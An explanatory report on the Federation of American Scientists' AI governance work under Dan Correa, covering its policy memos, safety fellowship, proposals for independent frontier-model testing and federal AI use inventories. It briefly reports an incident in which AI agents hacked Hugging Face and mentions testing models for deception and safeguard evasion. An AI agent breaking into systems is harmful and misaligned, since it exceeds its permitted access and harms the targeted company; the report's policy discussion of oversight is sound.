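# The Federation of American Scientists' AI governance agenda under Dan Correa

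## FAS, Dan Correa and the growth of the AI program

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) is a nonpartisan nonprofit in Washington that works on science, technology and security policy. Scientists who had helped build the atomic bomb founded it in 1945, and for most of its history nuclear weapons were its main concern. Under Dan Correa, who has led it since 2021, FAS has built an artificial intelligence (AI) governance program, with proposals on how the US government should test AI systems, fund safety research, use AI in its own agencies and deal with AI's effect on nuclear, biological and cyber risks.

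Outside experts write much of what FAS publishes. FAS recruits them, helps them write short proposals called policy memos, and introduces them to officials. This makes it harder to tell what FAS itself wants done about AI, so the best place to start is its history and working habits.

### From the atomic scientists to the Day One Project

Manhattan Project scientists founded FAS as the Federation of Atomic Scientists in November 1945 and gave it its present name the following January. Their first campaign was against the May-Johnson bill, which would have left the military with most of the control over atomic energy in peacetime. They wrote to members of Congress opposing the bill and backed the rival McMahon Act, which in 1946 gave control to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. They also campaigned for international control of atomic energy and for a National Science Foundation to fund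 basic research.

In a letter for the 2025 annual report, Correa emphasizes that FAS's founders worked to reduce nuclear danger while also lobbying hard for public investment in science. FAS's writers on AI likewise want protection from the technology, but also want the government to fund it, teach it and use it.

The scientists' movement faded and FAS became very small. Jeremy Stone, who took over as president in 1970, was its only employee for five years. Later staff made FAS known for publishing facts that governments preferred to keep quiet. Steven Aftergood ran a project on government secrecy from 1991 to 2021, and the Nuclear Information Project, under Hans Kristensen, still estimates from open sources how many warheads each nuclear state holds. The work was respected, but the budget was modest. FAS as a whole took in about $1.5 million in the fiscal year that ended in June 2017.

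Correa's background is in law and economics. He was the first employee of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, and then spent four years in the Obama White House as assistant director for innovation policy at the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to his Federation of American Scientists staff biography, *Daniel Correa*. He later ran a Stanford project that enlisted technical experts to write proposals the government could act on. He also sits on the board of another think tank interested in science funding, according to the Institute for Progress' *Dan Correa*.

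In 2019 Correa joined FAS to launch the Day One Project, which took up the Stanford idea on a larger scale. The name refers to the first day of a presidential term, when a new administration needs proposals it can carry out at once. He became acting president of FAS in January 2021, after his predecessor, Ali Nouri, left to join the Biden administration, and the board later made him chief executive. *FAS Announces Selection of Daniel Correa to Serve as Chief Executive Officer* quotes the board's chair and vice chair, who gave the Day One Project as the main reason for their confidence in him.

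### What Correa has said about AI

In the announcement of his appointment, Correa named biological and public health threats, the shortage of scientific and technical workers, and climate change, "and more," but did not mention AI. ChatGPT's release was still more than a year away, and few organizations like FAS would have included AI in such a list.

By September 2024, AI had become a leading priority for FAS. On September 11, FAS announced a grant of $1.5 million over 18 months from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, for work on AI and global security. The grant was about as large as FAS's entire revenue in fiscal 2017. In the organization's announcement, *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024), Correa linked AI to the atomic bomb and said FAS existed to respond to technologies that change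 the world. The next day, explaining why FAS had endorsed three AI bills in Congress, he talked about spreading AI's benefits more evenly and training people to work in the field, as well as developing AI safely.

In his 2025 letter, Correa lists work on AI's implications for "biorisks and nuclear weapons" among the year's achievements, along with work on wildfires and extreme heat. In May 2026, at a gala that FAS and FLI held to present the final report of a joint project, he said that advances in AI "are already outpacing our expectations" (Federation of American Scientists, 2026).

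These statements reflect a change of priority but contain very little policy. Neither they nor his own writing show whether Correa favors, for example, licensing AI developers or relying on voluntary commitments. FAS lists twelve pieces under his name between July 2021 and August 2026, and none has AI in its title. They deal with research funding, regional industry, space launch, and new kinds of independent laboratory. Correa seems to be an institution-builder whose lasting interest is how government funds and uses science. The AI agenda is his in the sense that he runs the organization that built it, but one has to look to other people for its content.

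### Policy entrepreneurship, and one sprint followed through

FAS calls its method policy entrepreneurship. *Policy Ideas for a Safer AI Future* (Stephenson, Langevin and Gerhardt, 2025) defines this as giving experts the tools, guidance and contacts to shape policies and take them directly to policymakers. Correa acknowledges in his letter that the practice predates the label, which is recent. The strongest example so far is from outside AI. FAS reports that two of its fellows, Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques, argued in a 2020 memo for "focused research organizations," independent labs that each pursue one large technical goal, and that by December 2025 the NSF was planning to fund labs of that type.

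FAS applied this method to AI most clearly in its 2024 AI Legislation Policy Sprint. In a policy sprint, FAS calls for memos on one subject, then selects, edits and publishes them as a set. Earlier Day One memos had mostly addressed federal agencies. This time FAS wanted bills, on the grounds that Congress had held many hearings on AI but passed none of the many frameworks before it.

*Share Your Ideas for AI Legislation* invited anyone with relevant expertise to send FAS a summary of an idea by March 29. FAS asked for "bipartisan and pragmatic" proposals that dealt with both risks and benefits. Staff planned to choose among them by April 10 and start work in the middle of the month. Each participant gave three or four hours a week and produced a memo of 1,000 to 3,000 words. In return, they got a mentor on the FAS staff, a technical editor, sessions with experienced policymakers and $1,500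 per accepted proposal. After publication, FAS aimed to have the writers pitch their ideas to policymakers and congressional staff by video. It promised to work on the proposals with its contacts in Congress but warned that it could not guarantee anyone would take them up.

This produced fifteen memos, which FAS presented in *New Legislative Proposals to Deploy Artificial Intelligence Strategically* (2024). Six were about education, from training teachers to protecting disabled students from monitoring software. Four were about research and innovation, including a visa for founders of national-security AI companies and legal protection for researchers who probe AI systems in good faith. Two were about health care. Only three were about trust and safety, and one of those covered children's voice recordings. On this evidence, FAS's AI program in 2024 was broad and gave little attention to severe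 risks from advanced systems.

The proposal in one of the other two safety memos advanced a long way, though it is hard to say who was responsible. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) asked Congress to create a national hub where companies, researchers, whistleblowers and the public could report AI failures, security breaches and near misses. Reporting would be voluntary, and confidential if the reporter wished. The hub would probably sit at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, because NIST works closely with industry and has no power to punish it. The proposal was modeled on the confidential system through which pilots report aviation hazards and on the public catalogs of software flaws. To encourage companies to take part, the government could give those that shared their reports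 earlier or fuller access to everyone else's. The hub would cost $10–25 million a year.

All four writers worked for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group with its own government affairs staff, as Robusto (2024) reported in *ARI Participates in Federation of American Scientists' AI Legislation Policy Sprint* on the day of publication. FAS's call had been open to teachers, labor organizers and journalists, but in this case the outside experts came from another Washington organization with a position to advance.

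Three months later, on September 20, 2024, Representative Deborah Ross and two colleagues introduced H.R. 9720, the *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024). The bill resembled the memo in its subject, its choice of NIST and its voluntary approach, but it would have done much less. It directed NIST to include AI security weaknesses in its existing database of software vulnerabilities, and to bring companies, academics and civil society together to *consider* a process for reporting incidents. NIST would then have had three years to report to Congress. The bill included no hub, whistleblower protection or new enforcement power, and every task depended on Congress providing the money.

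No public source shows that the memo influenced H.R. 9720. The idea was already in Congress before FAS published anything about it. Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis had introduced a bill with a public database of AI incidents in May 2024, which Croxton and colleagues discuss in their memo. Robusto (2025), in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, restated the proposal for ARI alone the following January. He welcomed H.R. 9720's progress and recorded ARI's support for it, but did not claim any part in it. This is only weak evidence that the memo had no influence, since advocates often let legislators take the credit. At most, the public record supports the conclusion that the memo added detail to an idea Congress was already considering.

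The House science committee approved the bill by voice vote on September 25, 2024, the last action listed on Open States' legislative tracking page, *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Ross tried again on June 18, 2026 with H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). This version is closer to what the ARI staff had asked for, since NIST would actually run a voluntary reporting program and support a national database, according to the House Science Committee's summary of H.R. 9333. Again, nothing beyond the similarity connects the bill to the memo.

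Besides publishing memos, FAS endorses bills in its own name. On September 11, 2024, the same House committee approved three AI bills that FAS had endorsed. One would have written into law and enlarged an NSF program that builds AI research capacity at historically Black, tribal and other minority-serving colleges. Another would have required NIST to produce guidance on AI for small businesses. The third would have provided NSF scholarships and fellowships in AI, including for schoolteachers. Committee approval only cleared the bills for a vote of the full House, as the Federation of American Scientists (2024) noted in its press release, and none appears to have become law before that Congress ended. FAS claimed no connection between these bills and the sprint memos. All three concerned access to AI rather than the dangers of the most capable systems.

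### The fellowship and the staff

In 2025 FAS started a program on those dangers, the AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship. It uses the sprint's method over a period of months and pays more attention to what happens after the memo is written. FAS ran the first cohort with the Aspen Institute, a policy and education nonprofit, from January to June 2025, and fellows worked about five hours a week. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*, applicants to that round had an advantage if they had already written for the Day One Project, were early in their careers or were new to public policy. When the round ended, Stephenson and colleagues presented six fellows and six memos, on subjects ranging from research into how AI models work internally to the use of AI in nuclear command systems.

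The current cohort runs from September 30, 2026 to February 28, 2027. Fellows receive $5,000, and the most specific and actionable memo and advocacy plan may earn another $1,000. The Federation of American Scientists asked applicants for both a concrete safety problem in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and a believable route to adoption, such as a law, standard or purchasing rule. Besides writing, the fellows meet as a group twice a month, see a staff mentor monthly, attend a retreat in California and present their memos in Washington in the final week.

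More than 3,700 people applied for the 2026 AI Safety Fellowship, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). If the new cohort is about the size of the first, FAS turned away well over 99% of them. FAS announced the fellows after a summer of alarming news, including an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and presented the fellowship as a response to such events. The number of applicants is good evidence that many people want to work on AI policy, but it doesn't show whether officials use what the fellows write. The six memos from 2025 are a small sample for judging that.

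The permanent AI staff is small and has been changing. Early on, Liam Alexander, a policy associate who has since left, produced a tracker of AI provisions in the fiscal year 2024 spending bills. Oliver Stephenson, a geophysicist who had used machine learning in disaster response and then advised on Capitol Hill, became associate director for AI and emerging technology. His name is on much of the program's output up to June 2026, but he has also left, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Oliver Stephenson*. Clara Langevin, who came from a World Economic Forum affiliate in Brazil where she worked on government purchasing of AI, wrote the October 2026 fellowship announcement. FAS has described her as an AI policy specialist, and the G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI and The Future* lists her as senior manager for AI policy. A separate Global Risk team under Jon Wolfsthal works on how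 AI affects nuclear and other weapons.

In the summer of 2026, FAS sought a director for its whole AI portfolio. The job description, *Director, AI Policy*, is the fullest public statement of what FAS intends the program to be. The director would manage a "multi-million dollar budget" and four lines of work: safety and security, fairness and trustworthiness, AI for public purposes such as science and energy, and the fellowships and sprints. FAS wanted a candidate who took catastrophic risk seriously without treating fairness or public benefit "as afterthoughts." Its earlier short statement of aims, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covered equity, bias and safe deployment but did not mention catastrophe.

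The posting also shows gaps in the program's expertise. The current team members it mentions specialize in fairness and transparency and in state and local government. FAS was also hiring for two mid-level posts. Its advertisement for one safety post, *Senior Manager, AI Safety and Security Policy*, offers a one-year term, renewable if funding allows, and puts the holder in charge of future rounds of the fellowship. In it, FAS lists AI safety proposals "that have shaped government policy" among its past achievements but does not name any. Applications for the director's job closed on July 24, 2026, and FAS does not appear to have named a director by early December.

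### Whose view is it?

FAS has a small staff and many outside writers, so the byline on a document matters a great deal. Most of its AI memos present the views of the fellows or sprint participants who wrote them. FAS selects and edits these memos, pays a modest stipend for them and helps to promote them, so it evidently thinks the ideas deserve a hearing, but publishing them does not mean it has adopted them. FAS can be careful about this distinction. In formal comments on draft NIST guidance about the misuse of AI models, it mentioned the sprint memo on legal protection for researchers as a proposal it "has published."

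Those comments are the most reliable evidence of FAS's positions. When FAS responds as an organization to an agency's request for public comment on a draft rule or guideline, the response represents its position, as does its endorsement of a bill. In its comments to NIST, for instance, FAS asked for stronger language on halting the development of models whose risks a company cannot manage. In March 2025, it also sent the Trump administration a long set of recommendations for the government's AI Action Plan under its own name.

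It is harder to tell whether reports and articles by staff represent FAS's position. A January 2026 report on AI and cyber risk (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) carries a notice that its views are those of its authors and not necessarily those of the funders or participants. This distances FLI and the workshop guests from the report's views but leaves open whether FAS as an organization agrees with them. In practice, senior people treat such work as the organization's own. Jedidah Isler, the chief science officer, called the May 2026 report on AI and global security "our report." Staff papers seem to be a good guide to FAS's thinking, though they carry less weight than a formal comment.

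The labels on the FAS website do not reliably show whether a publication states the organization's own position. "Policy memo" usually means an outside author, but Stephenson published a Day One memo in favor of a national AI laboratory at the Commerce Department in February 2026, while he was on the staff, and Correa is a named author of several Day One memos on other subjects. FAS also gave awards to Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal in May 2026 and praised their AI bills, but that praise did not amount to an endorsement.

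## Proposals for testing frontier AI and funding safety research

### Who checks the companies now

A company that builds a frontier AI model usually tests it for dangerous abilities itself or hires an outside firm it chooses. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh object to this in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). They point out that nobody takes a carmaker's word that a car is safe in a crash. The federal government could check the companies' claims, but it has few people who can do the work and usually sees a model before release only if the developer agrees.

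The agency closest to this role is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and shifted its focus more toward national security and foreign models. The Commerce Department describes it as industry's main government contact for testing, and it works through voluntary agreements with developers.

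CAISI is small, with about $15 million in funding for fiscal 2026, some of it a loan, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank on whose board Correa sits. The Trump administration requested $27 million for 2027, but IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan assigns it. Hiring is also hard because federal pay tops out at around $250,000, far below what AI companies offer, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*.

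Congress has not written CAISI into law either, so a commerce secretary can reshape it at will. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), proposed by four senators from both parties, would establish the center in law but limit it to voluntary best practices. A House bill listed on the tracking site Bill Sponsor, H.R. 8516, would also establish it. A June 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) refers to reports that CAISI was directed to stop publishing the results of its frontier model tests.

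On June 2, 2026, President Trump created another channel for testing AI models with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified benchmarks to measure how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners," whom they and the government choose together. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives August 1, 2026 as the deadline for setting up this process.

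The scheme is formally voluntary, and its terms prohibit using it to create a licensing requirement. It is also narrow, since a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

### Building expertise inside and beside the government

Joe O'Brien, a member of the first AI safety fellowship cohort, proposed a much larger CAISI, which he called "CAISI+," in the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* (June 2025). Its staff would test models for dangerous abilities and for behavior such as deception, do their own safety research, and warn the president in an emergency. The director would have unusual access for a Commerce Department official, including the right to put AI threats in the President's Daily Brief and to convene emergency meetings of the National Security Council's senior committees.

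The plan is ambitious largely because it includes a secure computing site. Some tests require a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals the weights has the model. O'Brien therefore proposed an isolated facility that could withstand attack by a foreign state. Less sensitive work would go to the Department of Energy's laboratories. He cites an estimate that the site would need 128 to 512 advanced processors, far fewer than the 16,000 in the cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024. He put setup at $155–275 million and running costs at $67–155 million a year. IFP's $84 million falls within his range for running costs, which makes it more believable, although IFP priced a somewhat different list of duties.

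O'Brien hoped for full capacity by early 2027, but on its present budget CAISI will fall far short of that. He anticipated a shortage of money and suggested building in stages or raising private funds through a new NIST foundation. However, he conceded that CAISI+ could not safely hold model weights without the secure site.

Access to models is another difficulty, because O'Brien did not ask for compulsory testing. He asked the White House to study whether existing emergency laws were enough and to tell Congress if the government needed new powers, such as subpoenas or a right of access to models. CAISI+ would also still answer to the commerce secretary. O'Brien wanted annual reports to Congress and a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) after three years, which would help Congress judge the quality of the work but do little to stop a secretary from suppressing it.

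In the Federation of American Scientists' February 2026 memo *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, Stephenson and his co-author Jacobs focus on hiring in making the case for a new federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) at Commerce. A university or nonprofit runs an FFRDC for a government sponsor, as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA, and it can compete for staff in ways that a government office cannot. According to Jacobs and Stephenson, AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the salary cap that applies to nearly all federal workers, and senior researchers at least five times the cap. The laboratory could not match the top salaries, but it could offer the freedom to publish, which has drawn many researchers from industry to universities.

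Jacobs and Stephenson estimate that a prototype with a few dozen staff would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, they point to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Staff at the new center would mostly study models that companies had already trained, which is far cheaper than building new ones. Recent FFRDCs have taken about 18 months to set up.

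An FFRDC depends on its sponsor for both work and money, and Jacobs and Stephenson describe how this can go wrong. The Energy Department drew complaints of micromanagement when it tightened oversight of its laboratories, while other centers have drifted beyond their missions. Jacobs and Stephenson propose that the sponsor set the goals and leave the methods to the laboratory.

Jacobs and Stephenson pay less attention to a conflict within the laboratory's mission. It would look for security flaws in American models and also help promote American AI exports, so a damaging finding about a US model would serve one aim at the expense of the other. The government would also still have to fund CAISI, because federal rules require a sponsor to have enough expertise to judge an FFRDC's work, and Jacobs and Stephenson rely on CAISI for that expertise.

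### Separating the tester from the interested parties

Garcia and Siegel Singh doubt that federal agencies will be able to do neutral technical work. They argue that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have reduced agencies' independence and exposed them to more partisan influence. They therefore propose that private auditors do the testing. A federal clearinghouse would accredit the auditors, pay for the system with voluntary fees from AI companies, and assign an auditor to each job.

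The assignment rule is the best part of the plan because an auditor whom a company picks and pays has a reason to please that company, even if the auditor is accredited.

The opt-in fees are the weakest part. A developer with something to hide can decline to join. If few companies join, the clearinghouse will have little money, and if one large developer supplies much of it, that developer can pressure the clearinghouse by threatening to leave. Companies need something in return for joining. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a rival scheme that offers them a trusted signal and "legal clarity," but it relies on a competitive market of licensed verifiers, where developers may look for a lenient one.

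Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* offers another option, a pooled fund under an independent nonprofit, partly to avoid antitrust problems when competitors contribute together. This would also keep the money out of a federal body. If partisan pressure is undermining agencies as Garcia and Siegel Singh describe, it could also affect their clearinghouse.

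The Federation of American Scientists has also published a memo on EO 14409 itself. The Federation objects that the NSA helps write the benchmarks and then decides which models meet them, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. A mistake would either delay a harmless product or allow a dangerous model to be released without safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* raises similar concerns about the secret benchmarks and the director's final say.

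The memo's solution is to bring in FFRDCs that already do classified work for the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute. It would work like this:

1. The agencies that EO 14409 names write the classified benchmarks, as they do now.
2. A developer volunteers a model. The Defense Department assigns the job to an FFRDC, and the developer gives that center access.
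3. The FFRDC tests the model on isolated computers. It might check whether the model can find and exploit software flaws, and whether its safeguards survive repeated attempts to get around them.
4. The FFRDC sends a classified report to its sponsor, rating the model on each standard as over the threshold, under it or undetermined.
5. The NSA director uses the report to decide whether the model is a covered frontier model.

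The Defense Department would pay $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, or start with a smaller one-year pilot. A full-time staff of 38 to 58, a figure the memo calls hypothetical, would do 15 to 30 evaluations a year. After the first year, each evaluation would therefore cost about $0.7 million to $3.3 million.

A cheaper recommendation, at about $2.5 million, is for NIST to write and publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, which EO 14409 does not set. A partner would have to show, for example, that it could keep a model secure and that early access would help it protect critical infrastructure. It could not be chosen because of a business relationship with the developer. Without published criteria, according to the memo, early access could go to companies with the right connections.

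FFRDCs do not depend on AI developers for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The memo concedes that the centers "are not perfectly insulated" but argues that they would still be a significant improvement on an agency that checks models against its own standards. GAO has criticized FFRDCs for noncompetitive contracts and weak oversight, which the memo treats as problems of cost and management that do not affect the centers' technical ability. The memo says CAISI should not do the testing because it has too few people to meet a 30-day deadline and because the administration wants to keep authority with the security agencies.

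These replies are reasonable, but they don't resolve one of the problems described in the memo. Developers cannot see what the government is testing for, and under this plan both the benchmarks and the reports would stay classified. The plan is modeled on FedRAMP, in which independent assessors check cloud services before agencies use them, but FedRAMP's security requirements are public. The plan would add a written technical record from outside the NSA director's office. A director could still overrule it, but there would be evidence that this had happened.

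| Design | Who tests | Who pays | Who decides | Voluntary for developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI+ (O'Brien) | Government staff at Commerce | Congress | The president and security officials, on CAISI+'s advice | Yes, unless Congress adds powers |
| National AI laboratory (Jacobs and Stephenson) | A new FFRDC | Congress, through Commerce | Commerce, for standards and export controls | Yes |
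| Evaluation clearinghouse (Garcia and Siegel Singh) | Accredited private auditors | AI companies, through fees | The clearinghouse, on who may audit and whom they audit | Yes, companies opt in |
| FFRDC testing under EO 14409 | Existing defense FFRDCs | Defense Department | NSA director | Yes |

FAS does not appear to have chosen among these designs, and more than one could be adopted. The EO 14409 plan could start soonest because the contracts and secure buildings already exist, but it is the least open. The clearinghouse does the most to separate testers from developers, but its income is the least certain. All of the designs need developers to cooperate. Meanwhile, NIST has begun a more modest program of independent evaluations on blind test data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

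### Paying for safety research

Two fellows in the 2025 cohort wrote memos on how to fund the science that AI testing depends on. Matteo Pistillo wrote about interpretability, the study of how an AI model's internal workings produce its behavior. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, he compared an industry estimate that reliable understanding was 5 to 10 years away with forecasts of human-level general systems as early as 2027. If both were right, the government would have to deploy powerful systems that nobody understood or fall behind countries that deployed them. He also expected practical gains sooner. Researchers who knew where a model stored a fact could correct it, or remove a secret, with less damage to the rest of the model.

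Pistillo wanted the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates research across agencies, to make interpretability a "strategic priority" in the national AI research plan. The White House budget office could then tell agencies to budget for it, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the NSF could ask Congress for the money, though he didn't propose an amount. He also wanted DARPA, the NSF and CAISI to sign agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups to look for security flaws in important systems and try to repair them.

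Finally, agencies buying AI for high-stakes work would favor the more interpretable product. There is no accepted way to rank models by interpretability, a problem Pistillo acknowledged and hoped the research would solve. He also accepted that interpretability has skeptics and that a safety strategy needs other tools.

*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) covered a wider range of problems: how to evaluate abilities that appear unexpectedly as models grow, how to protect hardware and model weights, and how to manage large numbers of AI agents that interact. The problem of managing agents looked speculative in June 2025, but much less so after the Hugging Face attack a year later.

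Kraprayoon asked DARPA and the NSF to lead a research consortium with companies and universities. The NSF would also run a fellowship for young researchers, some of whom would hand out small, fast grants, at a total cost of about $40 million a year. Agencies could begin without new money by redirecting 5–10% of their AI research funds, and the fellowship could start as a pilot of $5–10 million.

Kraprayoon argues that taxpayers should fund this research even though AI companies are rich. Companies fix the failures their customers notice, such as a chatbot that gives bad service, but they have less reason to pay for basic research, or for work on accidents among many companies' agents, where it is unclear who would be liable. Kraprayoon expects companies to join the consortium because they would get early use of the results and keep the commercial rights. Those benefits may attract companies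 to work on security tools they can sell, but they are a weaker reason to let outsiders study a model's most embarrassing behavior.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, also posted the memo as *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* and O'Brien's proposal as *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. Like ARI's incident-reporting memo, these are not solely FAS proposals.

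Unlike the other proposals, the call for interpretability research is one FAS has made in its own name. Its March 2025 comments on the AI Action Plan called for shared benchmarks, open research resources and a repository of interpretability techniques. They also recommended the research agreements and buying preference that Pistillo later developed. The comments went well beyond safety research, to faster adoption of AI and stronger government institutions.

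The administration published the plan in July 2025. It supported research on interpretability, control and robustness, and better ways to evaluate AI. FAS welcomed this and said that several proposals echoed its own. They may have echoed FAS's proposals, but Pistillo's memo cites other groups that were asking for the same things, so FAS can claim at most a share of the credit. FAS also criticized the plan for penalizing states whose AI rules the administration disliked, and for removing diversity and climate change from NIST's guidance on AI risk.

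FAS's main warning, that the plan would remain "aspirational" without money, staff and deadlines, has held up fairly well. IFP notes that the plan recommends action without binding agencies to it. The $27 million request for CAISI includes a $16 million expansion for rapid testing of frontier systems, study of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. EO 14409 also gave the budget office 30 days to find out whether existing grant programs had money for AI that detects software vulnerabilities. These are real steps, but neither creates the interpretability program that Pistillo and FAS wanted or anything like Kraprayoon's fellowship.

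### From voluntary rules to binding law

If testing stays voluntary, a company can withdraw when the results become inconvenient. Iris Liu (2026) addresses this problem in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, an essay FAS published in September. She accepts that voluntary rules are useful early on, since agencies can write them quickly and change them as the technology changes. She calls EO 14409 a good place to start but "a poor place to stop," and argues that voluntary rules become binding only if someone plans for it.

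Her successful example is the Cybersecurity Framework, which NIST published in 2014 as voluntary guidance. Two years later, officials reorganized the annual security audits of federal agencies around its categories, without a new law. In 2017 President Trump ordered agencies to use it, and the budget office could cut the technology budget requests of agencies that did poorly. Contractors followed because the government, their customer, had changed its rules. Several states, including Ohio and Utah, then gave companies that met such standards a defense in lawsuits over data breaches.

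Liu contrasts this with President Obama's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a set of voluntary principles from 2012 that the administration wanted to put into law. Industry thought the 2015 draft bill was too strict, privacy advocates thought it was full of loopholes, and no member of Congress introduced it. The government was not Facebook's customer, as Liu puts it, so it had no other way to apply pressure. It is a large buyer of AI, and she thinks it should use that position.

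Two cases cannot establish a general rule, and the successful one succeeded only partly. Liu says the framework is still voluntary for most private operators of critical infrastructure. Purchasing rules affect only companies that want federal contracts, and the next president can revoke an executive order. Congress would have to act to require testing of developers that would rather lose the government's business than submit to it.

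Still, the government already has purchasing power, and using it could strengthen some of the testing designs. The clearinghouse seems the best candidate, because an agency could require an audit from an accredited and neutrally assigned auditor before it buys a model. Developers would then have to opt in to sell to the government.

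## Proposals for the government's own use of AI

Liu's argument about purchasing power applies to far more than frontier models, since agencies also buy AI to look for fraud, review medical claims and help the police. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin 2026) describes the federal government as a "model user" of AI as well as a regulator, because how it runs its own systems influences what industry and the public expect. Contracts are the government's most direct means of influence. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *SOURCE CODE*, the framing report for ten memos on fairness, the terms of a purchase affect what vendors disclose, how agencies assess a system and which safeguards it has from the start.

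People harmed by a government system usually can't switch to another provider. Michigan used an automated system to look for fraud in unemployment claims, and most of its accusations were wrong. The framing report puts the error rate at 85%, while one of the ten memos, the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making*, puts it at 93%. Michigan abandoned the $47 million system, paid $20 million to settle a civil rights suit and spent another $78 million on a replacement.

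The federal government now uses AI on a large scale. On April 14, 2026, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, published a list of 3,611 AI uses that agencies had reported for 2025. About half of them, 1,818, were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Agencies classed 445 as high-impact, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). In a high-impact use, the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects.

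How fast use is growing is less clear. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105% in a year, and FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives nearly 70%. The higher figure is based on 1,757 uses, apparently an early count for 2024, while Brookings' percentages imply about 2,130 for that year. Some of the growth comes only from better reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425 because it began to list research projects, and the agency told FedScoop its actual use had not changed much. But the list omits the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

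Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government* (2026) describes the list as a massive transfer of decisions from people to machines. That description fits some of the high-impact uses, but many other entries are back-office tools.

### The AI use case inventories

These figures come from AI use case inventories, the public lists each agency must keep of the ways it uses AI. President Trump ordered the first inventories in 2020, Congress later wrote the requirement into law, and the Biden administration asked for much more detail about risks. In early 2025, OMB was preparing to rewrite Biden's rules.

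On March 6, FAS and 16 other organizations, including Mozilla, Public Citizen and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, asked OMB and the White House science office to keep the existing level of detail in federal agencies' AI use case inventories. They argued in *A Call to Uphold OMB Guidance on Federal Agency Use Case Inventories* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025) that the inventories let the public check how agencies spend money, help agencies learn what works, and show vendors what the government needs. They also reminded the administration that Trump had started the inventories. Correa supported the request in a press release (Federation of American Scientists, 2025). The release gave as an example of useful disclosure the Department of Homeland Security, which had reported 29 high-risk uses and documented how it was reducing the risks of 24 of them.

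The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) did most of what FAS wanted. Its April 2025 memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, replaced the Biden rules but kept the inventories and the chief AI officers who oversee them. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* also describes this continuity. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to report details such as each system's purpose, outputs, data and vendor. For high-impact systems in operation, they also had to report on testing, independent review, monitoring and appeals. Agencies could not withhold a use from the public to avoid embarrassment, but they could report 20 common uses, such as drafting documents and writing code, collectively.

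The law required the inventories anyway, so the letter can't be credited with their survival. It may have helped preserve their detail, but there is no direct evidence of that.

Many agencies have left out required information about risk. Brookings found that some of it was missing for more than 85% of the high-impact AI uses in operation. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policy, told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs had published less about its safeguards than the year before.

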